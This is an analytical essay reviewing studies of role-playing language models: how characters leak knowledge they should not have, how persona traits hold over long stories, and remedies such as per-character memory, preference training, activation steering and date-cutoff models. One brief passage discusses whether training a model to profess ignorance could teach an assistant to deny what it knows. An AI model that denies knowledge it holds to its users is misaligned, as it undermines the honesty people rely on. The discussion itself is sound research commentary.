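When a simulated servant blurts out a secret she never heard, it is tempting to say that the model has dropped the part. A model has a stable persona if it goes on speaking and acting as the same character while the conversation gets longer and changes subject. That can mean at least three things:

- Steady traits and tone: a surly guard is still surly after fifty exchanges.
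- Steady knowledge limits: the guard still doesn't know what is in the locked chest.
- Staying out of the assistant's voice: the guard doesn't offer the player a list of helpful tips or mention that he is an AI.

A model can keep a character's traits while leaking knowledge the character shouldn't have. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, a character dismisses a conversation as drunken rambling about a lost glove. He sounds nothing like a chatbot, but he shouldn't have known about the glove because he couldn't hear the conversation.

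A model can also fall back into the assistant's voice without leaking anything. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, told Qwen 3 32B that it was an economist and asked where it came from. It replied that Alibaba's Tongyi Lab had developed it. "You are an economist" could be a request for help with economics, though, rather than a request to play a role.

### Taking the character sheet away

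Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, measured how much of a character's behaviour comes from its description and how much from the model. They took 20 English short stories and 20 Chinese drama scripts, stopped each one 50 to 70 per cent of the way through, and had six models play the characters from there. Each character has a card that lists traits, manner of speech, relationships and private knowledge. A judge model picked out 3,846 moments at which a character made a choice with consequences. The researchers then compared three things at each moment:

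1. What the card calls for. The judge reads the card and the situation, but not the action, and chooses from five levels of force. They run from giving way to crossing a line by violence, threats, theft or deception. The judge may add one neighbouring level.
2. What the character did, on the same scale.
3. What the model does without the card. The researchers replace the card with "You are a character in this story" and run the moment again. The model keeps the character's name, location, memories and history.

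If the character acted as the card suggests and the model without the card chose a different level, the card gets the credit.

The researchers also interviewed the characters at five points in each story, using a separate copy of the conversation so that the interview didn't affect the plot. A judge scored the answers out of 100 against the card. One question concerned a fact from another character's private knowledge. For example, Sela, a shopkeeper's daughter in a town short of water, was asked what happens when someone puts wine and fruit into a magical mug. At the first interview, the judge also checked for leaks. It counted a leak only if the answer showed that the character knew the fact, so guesses and evasions didn't count.

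| Model | Average traits score | Characters who leaked | Acted as the card suggests (%) | Card made the difference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96.4 | 7 of 73 | 86 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 96.3 | 6 of 74 | 83 | 7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.7 | 9 of 76 | 80 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 94.3 | 9 of 75 | 86 | 18 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 93.3 | 11 of 75 | 84 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.9 | 9 of 71 | 83 | 16 |

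In all, 51 of 444 characters (11.5 per cent) leaked, although the models portrayed the characters' traits very well. The models with the highest trait scores leaked slightly less, but a difference between 6 and 11 leaks could easily be chance. The leak rate is also approximate, because a majority of the researchers agreed with the judge on 88 of the 100 verdicts they checked, half of which were leaks.

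The cards may have caused some of these leaks. Each has a section headed "you do not know", and Sela's includes the fact that a woman called Yola drinks white wine mixed with fruit every morning. The model reads the card each time Sela acts, so listing what she doesn't know gives the model that information, as the ledger did in the *Toy Story* game. Zhang and colleagues screened out stories that any of the models knew from training, so the prompt is the most likely source. They could test this by deleting the section and repeating the interviews.

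### Characters who describe themselves correctly and act differently

Isolde Varne is a character who keeps two tradesmen waiting in her manor for their pay. She puts her own supremacy above any moral restraint. When Claude played her, it stated this priority in every interview and scored 100 for traits. But at one point where her character card called for force, it backed down and did something more cautious, as the model also did without the card.

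In about three out of four choices, the action the model took without the card was already one the card allowed. A model can therefore stay in character most of the time because the card allows what it would have done anyway. The card was no more likely to change the actions of characters with higher traits scores. The correlation ranged from −0.22 to +0.09, depending on the model.

The last column of the table only roughly measures the card's influence. The rerun keeps a history that the model produced with the card in place, so some of the card's influence remains, which makes the card look less important than it is. Two runs of the same prompt can also differ by chance, which makes the card look more important than it is.

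The card does keep a character's traits steady. When GPT-5.5 played all 40 stories without cards, its characters averaged 79 for traits, graded against the cards it hadn't been given, and lost 13 points between the first interview and the last. With cards, scores hardly changed. The 79 is also a baseline for other interview scores, because a model can reach it by inferring the character from the plot.

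### Consistency over a long story

Ma and colleagues tested whether a narrator could keep a story consistent for up to 100 turns. Each film plot they used comes with a ledger of facts, a sequence of plot points and about a dozen commitments, such as a rule that a betrayal must come after an alliance. A second model acts as a difficult player who might try to skip to the ending or accuse the villain without evidence.

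After each of the narrator's replies, an auditor model checks for three faults: contradicting the ledger, breaking a commitment and ignoring what the player did. In the story based on *Alien*, for instance, the ledger had Dallas on the bridge, but the narrator put him in a doorway without explaining how he got there. If a second check confirms a fault, the game ends. Otherwise the auditor updates the ledger and the game continues.

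GPT-5.2 did best of the six models. It lasted 33 turns on average, compared with 2.9 for Kimi-K2.5, and was still going after 20 turns in 42 of the 100 stories. A narrator with a constant 4.2 per cent chance of a fault on each turn would also reach turn 20 about 42 per cent of the time (0.958²⁰ ≈ 0.42), so the 20-turn result doesn't show that GPT-5.2 gradually lost track of the story. That narrator would last only about 23 turns on average, so GPT-5.2's risk per turn apparently fell, perhaps because the hardest stories ended early.

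The narrator contradicted the ledger in 40 to 68 per cent of games, depending on the model, and broke a commitment in 24 to 54 per cent. Ma and colleagues don't report how often the narrator revealed information too early. Broken commitments include some of those cases, but they also include skipping a required step in the plot. The rate of broken commitments also depends on the auditor. With GPT-4o-mini as the narrator, three auditors found them in 26, 32 and 41 per cent of games.

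Indiana Jones's complaint about snakes is an early disclosure but not a leak. In the specification for *Raiders of the Lost Ark*, his fear is supposed to come out only in the Well of Souls, a chamber full of snakes, but the narrator had him say "Snakes... why'd it have to be snakes?" in the temple near the start. The line is very typical of him, so a judge who scored only his personality would probably have rated it highly.

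### An author who does all the voices

One explanation for leaks is that the same model writes every character's lines. Shanahan and colleagues gave an early version of this view in 2023, describing a chatbot as "role-play all the way down", with no true voice underneath. They were discussing base models, which developers have not yet trained to be assistants, and they warned that such training might blur the distinction between the model and the characters it simulates.

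Marks and colleagues use the comparison with an author to explain errors. If a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known the correct temperature. A leak is the reverse of the second case, because the author knows something the character doesn't and lets it into the dialogue.

If this explanation is right, both base models and assistants should leak. Leaks should appear in narration and in actions, even when nobody asked for the information. It should also make little difference whether the model speaks as the character or writes the character's lines as an author.

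### An assistant who wants to help

The other explanation is that training has given the model a helpful, well-informed assistant persona, which affects its replies when it plays somebody else. Lu and colleagues looked for this persona inside three open models. They had each model answer the same 240 questions in 275 roles and averaged its activations for each role. They did the same for its ordinary assistant replies. They then subtracted the average for the roles from the average for the assistant and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis.

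This direction is close to the one along which the roles differ most. Consultants and reviewers are near the assistant's end, and ghosts and bards are near the other. When the researchers pushed Qwen's activations away from the assistant's end, the economist who had said he came from Alibaba said instead that he was born in São Paulo. Pushing further made the models' responses more theatrical or mystical.

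If this explanation is right, leaks should be most common when they help the user, for example by answering a direct question. They should often appear with other assistant habits, such as politeness or caution. Pushing the activations away from the assistant's end should make leaks less common.

### Which findings fit

*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* found similar leak rates for role play and authorship, which favours the author explanation. The *Toy Story* narrator's mention of Buzz Lightyear also favours it, because the mention helped nobody. A simple version of the assistant explanation is hard to reconcile with the proprietary models, most of which leaked almost nothing even though their makers train them thoroughly to be helpful.

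The simulated pupils who accepted any correction fit the assistant explanation better, because an assistant's training rewards correct answers, while an author has no obvious reason to make every pupil so easy to teach. Zhang and colleagues found a tendency toward caution that also fits. Without the card, the model acted less forcefully than the card allowed in about one choice in six, and more forcefully in one in ten.

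Marks and colleagues describe a test in which the assistant's preferences affected another speaker's words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a message from a user who would flip a coin and ask for a puzzle about dice if it landed heads, or help with poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. The model wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions of the test, the base model typically gave each outcome about the same probability. The assistant's knowledge might also affect another speaker's words, but the test doesn't show that.

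Other findings fit both explanations. Characters leaked most when a companion asked directly what someone had said. An assistant would tend to answer, and an author would expect a question in a story to get an answer. Both explanations also fit the case where Marie Curie says she doesn't know the 46th president and then her husband tells her the name. The effect of rearranging a prompt's data fields doesn't follow from either explanation.

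Both explanations can be true. Marks and colleagues discuss the possibility that one persona plays another, so the assistant could be the actor who plays the Roman. I think the author explanation accounts for more of the leaks about overheard speech and hidden objects, and the assistant explanation accounts for more of the failures with pupils and customers.

A fairly simple experiment could help separate them. Researchers could run the overheard-speech scenes on one of the open models while moving its activations along the Assistant Axis. Lu and colleagues did not test what their characters knew. The experiment would need controls in which the character hears the speech, because a model that has turned mystical may stop mentioning gloves whether or not the character heard it.

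### Is a leak a sign of instability?

A single leak is better evidence that a model lacks information control than that its persona is unstable. Many leaks occur in a character's first reply, before the persona has had time to change, and the character's tone often stays the same. Better record-keeping can also reduce this kind of error without changing the persona. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a memory system, broken commitments fell from 26 to 4 per cent of games, though the narrator ignored the player more often (38 per cent, up from 13).

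Some leaks do show that the model has stopped playing the persona. When the simulated child added a note about what children of that age understand, the model had lost both the child's voice and the limit on the child's knowledge. A simulated pupil who diagnoses his own misconception in a teacher's words is a similar case. Leaks that become more frequent during a conversation would also suggest that the persona is unstable, but the evidence from simulated pupils doesn't settle whether this happens.

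When a model leaks late in a conversation, it may simply be responding to the question it was just asked. In conversations of up to 15 turns, Lu and colleagues found that the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the reply fell on the Assistant Axis, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Coding questions kept the models near the assistant end of the axis, while emotional conversations and discussions of the model's own nature moved them away from it.

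Characters who failed Zhang and colleagues' test of whether a persona is present did not consistently act less like their cards. Under Claude, Gemini and Qwen, they acted as the card suggests slightly more often than those who passed. A character fails the test by leaking knowledge or by scoring low for traits or relationships. This roughly treats knowledge as part of who a character is, so that a Sela who knows Yola's morning routine is no longer Sela. But a single pass-or-fail result doesn't show a developer which fault to fix. It would be more useful to compare the traits scores of the 51 characters who leaked with those of the rest.

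### Judging a model by the characters it plays

Isolde's perfect interview shows how personality tests for models can mislead. Asking a persona to describe itself tests whether the model knows the description, and the persona's behaviour has to be checked separately. This also applies to the assistant persona. A chatbot that describes itself as discreet may or may not keep a user's secret, and a leak about the location of a letter while it plays a butler is poor evidence either way. To find out, a tester should give the assistant something confidential and see what it does.

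Training a model to keep its characters within the limits of their knowledge could conceivably affect the assistant's honesty. Marks and colleagues argue that developers should not teach an assistant to deny knowing its confidential instructions, because it may learn to be the sort of character that lies. They recommend an answer like "I can't say" over "I don't know". But a model playing a servant who hasn't read a letter has to say "I don't know" when asked about its contents, even though the model has just read them.

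By their reasoning, training a model on characters who profess ignorance should be safe if the role is clear. They point out that praising a child for playing a bully in a school play teaches the child to act, whereas praise for real bullying teaches the child to bully. A developer could test this by training a model this way and then checking whether the assistant becomes more willing to deny what it knows.

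## Restricting what the model can use

A developer who tells a model that the butler hasn't read a letter still leaves the letter in the model's input. The character view in Zhang's experiments removes the fact from the scene, but it covers only one scene at a time and doesn't change the model's weights. A developer can also intervene earlier by dividing up the memory in which the model looks things up, training the model to stay within a character's knowledge, or training a new model on text that doesn't contain the facts.

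### Dividing a novel's memory by character

ReverieMem, the memory system that Tang and colleagues built for characters from novels, prepares a separate memory for each main character before anyone starts chatting. They did this for 50 characters in eight novels, including *Dracula* and *A Study in Scarlet*, the first Sherlock Holmes story. A language model does most of the preparation:

1. It splits the novel into scenes and notes which characters are present.
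2. For each character in a scene, it writes a first-person summary of what that character did, felt and perceived, without seeing later scenes. Watson's summary of his first meeting with Holmes records his surprise that Holmes knew he had been in Afghanistan.
3. It extracts separate facts, such as (Drebber, went to, Euston Station), and adds the cause if the text gives one.
4. It tags each fact with the characters who can know it and the reason. For example, members of the Reform Club can know about Phileas Fogg's photograph because it hangs in the club.

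The researchers then check the facts and tags against the scene, and correct or remove the doubtful ones.

If V(f) is the set of characters tagged for fact f, a search on behalf of character c covers only

F_c = {f : c ∈ V(f)}.

When a user asks the character a question, the system first finds the most similar scenes in the character's memory. The model uses these scenes to write a narrower question about a missing detail, and the system retrieves matching facts from F_c. These two steps repeat until the model has enough to answer or reaches a set number of rounds. The prompt tells the model to reply only from these scenes and facts, and to say so in the character's voice if they don't support an answer.

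### Recall and refusal

Tang and colleagues tested this with 4,386 multiple-choice questions, each put to a character at a given point in the story. The character could know the answer to 2,442 of them. For the other 1,944, which the character could not know, the correct choice is "I cannot answer this from my own knowledge." For example, Dr Seward in *Dracula* should be able to say where his escaped patient went, because he found him there, but not whom Lucy has been imitating, because at that point she has mentioned it only in her private diary.

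The score is a harmonic mean weighted by the number of questions of each kind. With n₁ recall questions answered at accuracy r and n₂ refusal questions answered at accuracy f, it is

(n₁ + n₂) / (n₁/r + n₂/f).

ReverieMem got 68.1 per cent of the recall questions and 81.2 per cent of the refusal questions right, so its score is 4,386 / (2,442/0.681 + 1,944/0.812) = 4,386 / 5,980, or 73.3 per cent. The table compares it with other systems and with altered versions of itself, all running on GPT-5-mini:

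| System | Recall | Refusal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character description only | 36.4 | 38.2 | 37.2 |
| Ordinary search of the whole book | 63.8 | 10.0 | 18.9 |
| BookWorld, an earlier system for characters from novels | 41.6 | 35.5 | 38.7 |
| ReverieMem | 68.1 | 81.2 | 73.3 |
| ReverieMem without scene memories | 79.6 | 47.0 | 60.9 |
| ReverieMem without separate facts | 10.8 | 93.1 | 17.8 |
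| ReverieMem ignoring the tags | 55.0 | 49.8 | 52.6 |
| ReverieMem with shuffled tags | 30.5 | 77.2 | 41.6 |

Ordinary search and ReverieMem without its separate facts score nearly the same, but for opposite reasons. Characters using ordinary search can draw on anything in the book and almost never refuse to answer, while those using ReverieMem without the separate facts have so little information that they refuse almost everything.

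Shuffling the tags cut recall by more than half but barely changed the refusal rate, so a tester who counted only refusals would hardly notice that the tags no longer matched who knew what. Ignoring the tags also lowered recall, even though the model could then find every fact. Facts about other characters may have crowded out the useful ones.

ReverieMem has an advantage in this test because the same tags determine which facts it can find and which answers count as right. If a fact is tagged for Seward, the right answer is to state it; otherwise, the right answer is to refuse. The other systems had no access to the tags. ReverieMem's lead of 34.6 points over BookWorld therefore shows that correct tags are very useful, but doesn't test whether these tags are correct. That would require other readers to decide independently what each character knows, which Tang and colleagues leave to future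 work.

A failure to refuse isn't always a leak, either. When asked whom Lucy imitated, BookWorld's Seward wrongly named an old man called Mr Swales. When ReverieMem fails to refuse, its search has not supplied the fact it was asked for, so the model must be guessing, inferring the answer from something else or remembering the novel from training. Counting how often these answers are true, as Han and colleagues did for Shakespeare and Beth Harmon, would help separate leaks from guesses.

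The extra steps also use more tokens and time. ReverieMem averaged 3,881 tokens and 6.4 seconds per reply, compared with 1,655 tokens and 3.0 seconds for a character description alone. These figures don't include building the memory.

### Facts that a novel reveals late

Characters often know facts long before the reader does. Jefferson Hope, the murderer in *A Study in Scarlet*, knows from the beginning why he is hunting Drebber, but Conan Doyle explains it only after Hope's arrest. In the benchmark, ReverieMem excludes facts that the novel introduces in later scenes. A simulated Hope would therefore presumably not know his own motive before his arrest, which is over-suppression.

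*Narrative World Model* (Saifullah, Kornmaier and colleagues, 2026) stores the order in which events happen separately from the order in which the story reveals them. Its records also have fields for what each character knows and doesn't know, and for the chapters in which a fact holds. A writer can ask who knew a secret in chapter 12 and when they learned it. Using these records, a model correctly answered 89.8 per cent of 176 questions that required evidence from at least two chapters, compared with 57.4 per cent when the same model used Graphiti, a general-purpose memory for AI agents.

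The system is for novelists who are still writing, so its search stops at the current chapter and would miss Hope's motive too. But a role-play system with the whole book could use both orders to give Hope his motive from the start and withhold it from Watson until the arrest. Saifullah and colleagues tested questions about stories, not role play.

### Training a model to be baffled

Dividing the memory doesn't remove what the model learned in training. In 2023, Shao and colleagues tried to address this with further training. For each of their nine figures, GPT-3.5 turned an article about the person into between 1,400 and 2,200 scenes, written as scripts that included that person's thoughts but no one else's. The researchers then trained a separate copy of LLaMA 7B, a small open model, on each person's scenes.

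A small number of these were "protective scenes", in which a visitor keeps asking about things the character can't know and the character is bewildered. After this training, the models also claimed ignorance when asked new questions of the same sort. Shao and colleagues call this forgetting, but they also describe the models as "pretending to be unaware", which seems more accurate because the training rewards bewildered replies and does nothing specifically to remove the knowledge of Python.

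*ERABAL* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used harder training questions. A model takes a true statement about a character, alters it and hides the false version in a question, much like asking Harry Potter how he became a Slytherin. It then writes one reply that fits the true statement and one that goes along with the false one. The researchers first trained models to produce the replies that fit the true statements. They then used direct preference optimisation, which makes the better reply in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

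This training raised Mistral-7B's score for rejecting questions beyond the character's knowledge from 0.77 to 0.89, and its score for accurate knowledge of the character from 5.17 to 6.45. Training therefore doesn't have to make a character hold back more on everything. But when Harry corrects the interviewer, he is using what he knows about himself rather than withholding something he shouldn't know, so these questions train the model only indirectly to avoid leaks.

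Liu and An's team found a clearer cost. Liu, An and colleagues (2024), in *Tell Me What You Don’t Know*, compared two kinds of further training with a method that changes a model's activations while it replies:

1. For each character, they collect questions the character should refuse and questions the character should answer.
2. They record the model's activations for both sets and subtract one from the other, pair by pair, in each layer.
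3. They average the differences to get a direction associated with refusal, and set to zero the components that vary too much between pairs.
4. When a user asks something, they use this direction to shift the model's activations towards refusal.

The table gives average scores from 0 to 2 for four small models. LoRA is a low-compute form of further training that adjusts only a small set of added weights.

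| Method | Questions the character can answer | Questions about another story | Questions with a false premise | Events the character missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 1.87 | 1.81 | 1.04 | 0.94 |
| Training all weights | 1.75 | 1.97 | 1.15 | 1.02 |
| LoRA | 1.72 | 1.95 | 1.18 | 1.15 |
| Shifting activations | 1.86 | 1.94 | 1.15 | 1.07 |

Both kinds of training lowered the models' scores on questions the character could answer, by 0.12 and 0.15 points, while shifting the activations lowered them by only 0.01. But no method did well on questions about events the character had missed, such as a farewell Gandalf didn't attend. When people rather than GPT-4o scored the replies to these questions, shifting the activations left the score at 1.02, while both kinds of training raised it to 1.14.

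The models' activations suggest why. Linear probes could easily distinguish questions about another story from questions the character should answer, but they were less accurate on questions about events the character had missed. A push towards refusal can't help much if the model represents questions about missed events in nearly the same way as questions the character should answer. It is also hard to tell from the scores how many leaks there were, because each score averages several qualities of the reply.

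GPT-4o scored 1.99 out of 2 in this test on questions about another story, as when a user asks Gandalf about Harry Potter's aunt. But when it played Shakespeare and Han and colleagues asked about people like Beth Harmon, it refused only about a tenth of the time. Their test made the character choose from a list of options, while this one let it reply freely. Although GPT-4o also wrote the questions and judged the answers in this test, the difference in results makes it more likely that the multiple-choice format caused many of Shakespeare's failures.

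More recent work trains models to reason about the character before replying. *Character-R1* (2026) rewards the model for retrieving and checking the character's attributes, including hidden secrets, in its reasoning. *MemRole* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also gives each character a separate memory, which contains summaries only of earlier scenes in which that character was physically present. It trains the model to work out which of these memories are relevant to the current decision.

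Li and colleagues also noticed that scene descriptions in role-play prompts often reveal what the character will decide. A model can then copy the decision from the prompt, so they removed these spoilers. After training, their larger model scored 15.2 points higher on role play that draws on a character's memories. The evaluation measures how well a character uses memories and whether its decisions make sense, so it doesn't show how much the restricted memory reduces leaks.

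Training for role play can also damage other abilities. The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) found that this training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score for knowledge of its role-play settings from 1.9 to 38.1, but made the model significantly worse at general agent tasks. That loss could matter for an assistant that only sometimes plays a part, though it might not for a game character.

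### Training text that stops at a date

Prompted cutoffs ask a model to ignore what it learned about later years. A model trained only on text from before a certain date can't reveal later facts, however it is prompted, unless some slipped into its training text. Several such models now exist. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) adds Polish models trained on text from before 1918, and lists ChronoGPT, which has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024, and Ranke-4B, which has cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. The 2018 version of ChronoGPT could play a football fan who doesn't know that Argentina won the 2022 World Cup.

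Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model, on about 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. They removed modern additions to the scanned books, such as library stamps, web addresses and editors' credits.

The model then had to learn to answer questions. Developers usually teach this with examples written by people today or by modern models, which would bring back modern words and ideas. Luo and colleagues limited each example answer to words from a particular period passage, plus a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". For most of the examples, the 1913 model itself learned to write a question for each answer.

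To check the cutoff, they measured how surprising the model found descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. The measure is

−log₂ P(description and year) / length in bytes,

so a less probable text gets a higher number. The numbers rose around the cutoff and stayed higher for later events, while those of a modern Llama model remained flat.

*Lüshi-1840* (2026) uses a similar check on a classical Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840. The test text includes a history of the Qing dynasty, compiled between 1914 and 1927, that covers events year by year before and after the cutoff. According to the paper, this is better than asking the model questions, because a wrong answer may mean only that the model is bad at following instructions.

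Luo and colleagues also asked one version of TypewriterLM about 576 events before the cutoff and 1,168 after it. The model gave the right year and some correct further information for 6.2 per cent of the earlier events and 0.1 per cent of the later ones, which amounts to a single event. But the model recalls so few events that this test will miss most leaks. If it recalled leaked later events at the same rate as earlier ones, one recalled event would suggest that about 16 had slipped into the training text.

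Some later text had certainly entered the training data. The model had learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both to journals and other serials that began before 1913. Their later volumes were included because the library catalogue dated every volume by the year the series started. Luo and colleagues also report that Talkie-1930, the larger model whose output sounded too modern for the nineteenth century, could name the US president in 1936.

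These models are also much less capable than modern ones. On easy school science questions, TypewriterLM got 43.3 per cent right and Talkie-1930 got 55.8, compared with 77.4 for Qwen3-4B, a modern model with fewer parameters than either. Part of the gap comes from the modern wording of the questions. On a test of everyday common sense, TypewriterLM scored 36.2 per cent and Qwen3-4B scored 66.2. When the researchers rewrote the questions in old-fashioned prose, TypewriterLM rose to 40.0 and Qwen3-4B fell to 54.0, which still left a gap of 14 points. A less capable model may also play a character worse in other ways.

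A date is also the wrong kind of limit for many characters. Suppose a lady and her servant live in the same house in 1910, and the only relevant difference is that she has read a letter from the bank. A model trained on text from before 1911 can play either of them, but only the prompt separates what they know, and the model can leak the letter from the prompt as any other model might. Its training text can also cover much that a servant wouldn't know. Almost 98 per cent of TypewriterLM's training text, for example, came from books in Harvard's libraries, which cover law, science and philosophy. Training a model of Caesar's day would take far more text from before 44 BC than survives.

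### Who decides what the character knows

All these remedies work only if someone can correctly specify what the character knows. This is easy in the werewolf game that *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* describes, because the rules determine what each player knows. If the seer checks another player's role at night, the program puts the result only in the seer's prompt. A novel has no such rules, and even careful readers can misjudge what a character knows.

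In one example, Tang and colleagues tag Drebber's trip to Euston Station as something that Hope and Drebber's companion Stangerson can know, because Stangerson went with him and Hope followed them. But the fact comes from the scene in which Hope confesses after his arrest, and in the novel Holmes and Watson are listening, so they know it from then on. The tag may be meant to record only who knew at the time of the journey, but a model that relied on it to play Watson after the confession would deny having heard part of that confession.

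The rule in *MemRole*, that a character remembers the scenes in which they were present, would give Watson the right knowledge here. It would fail for Zhang's characters, who were present when someone spoke but couldn't hear or understand the words, unless the scene summary accounted for this. With training, whoever writes the examples decides what the character knows. Shao and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to write theirs, so GPT-3.5 had to determine what would baffle Caesar or Beethoven. A cutoff date requires fewer decisions, but as the misdated journals show, a document's date can be wrong.

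Tang and colleagues discarded questions when it was unclear whether the character could know the answer. That is sensible for a benchmark, but a user chatting with Watson can still ask such questions.
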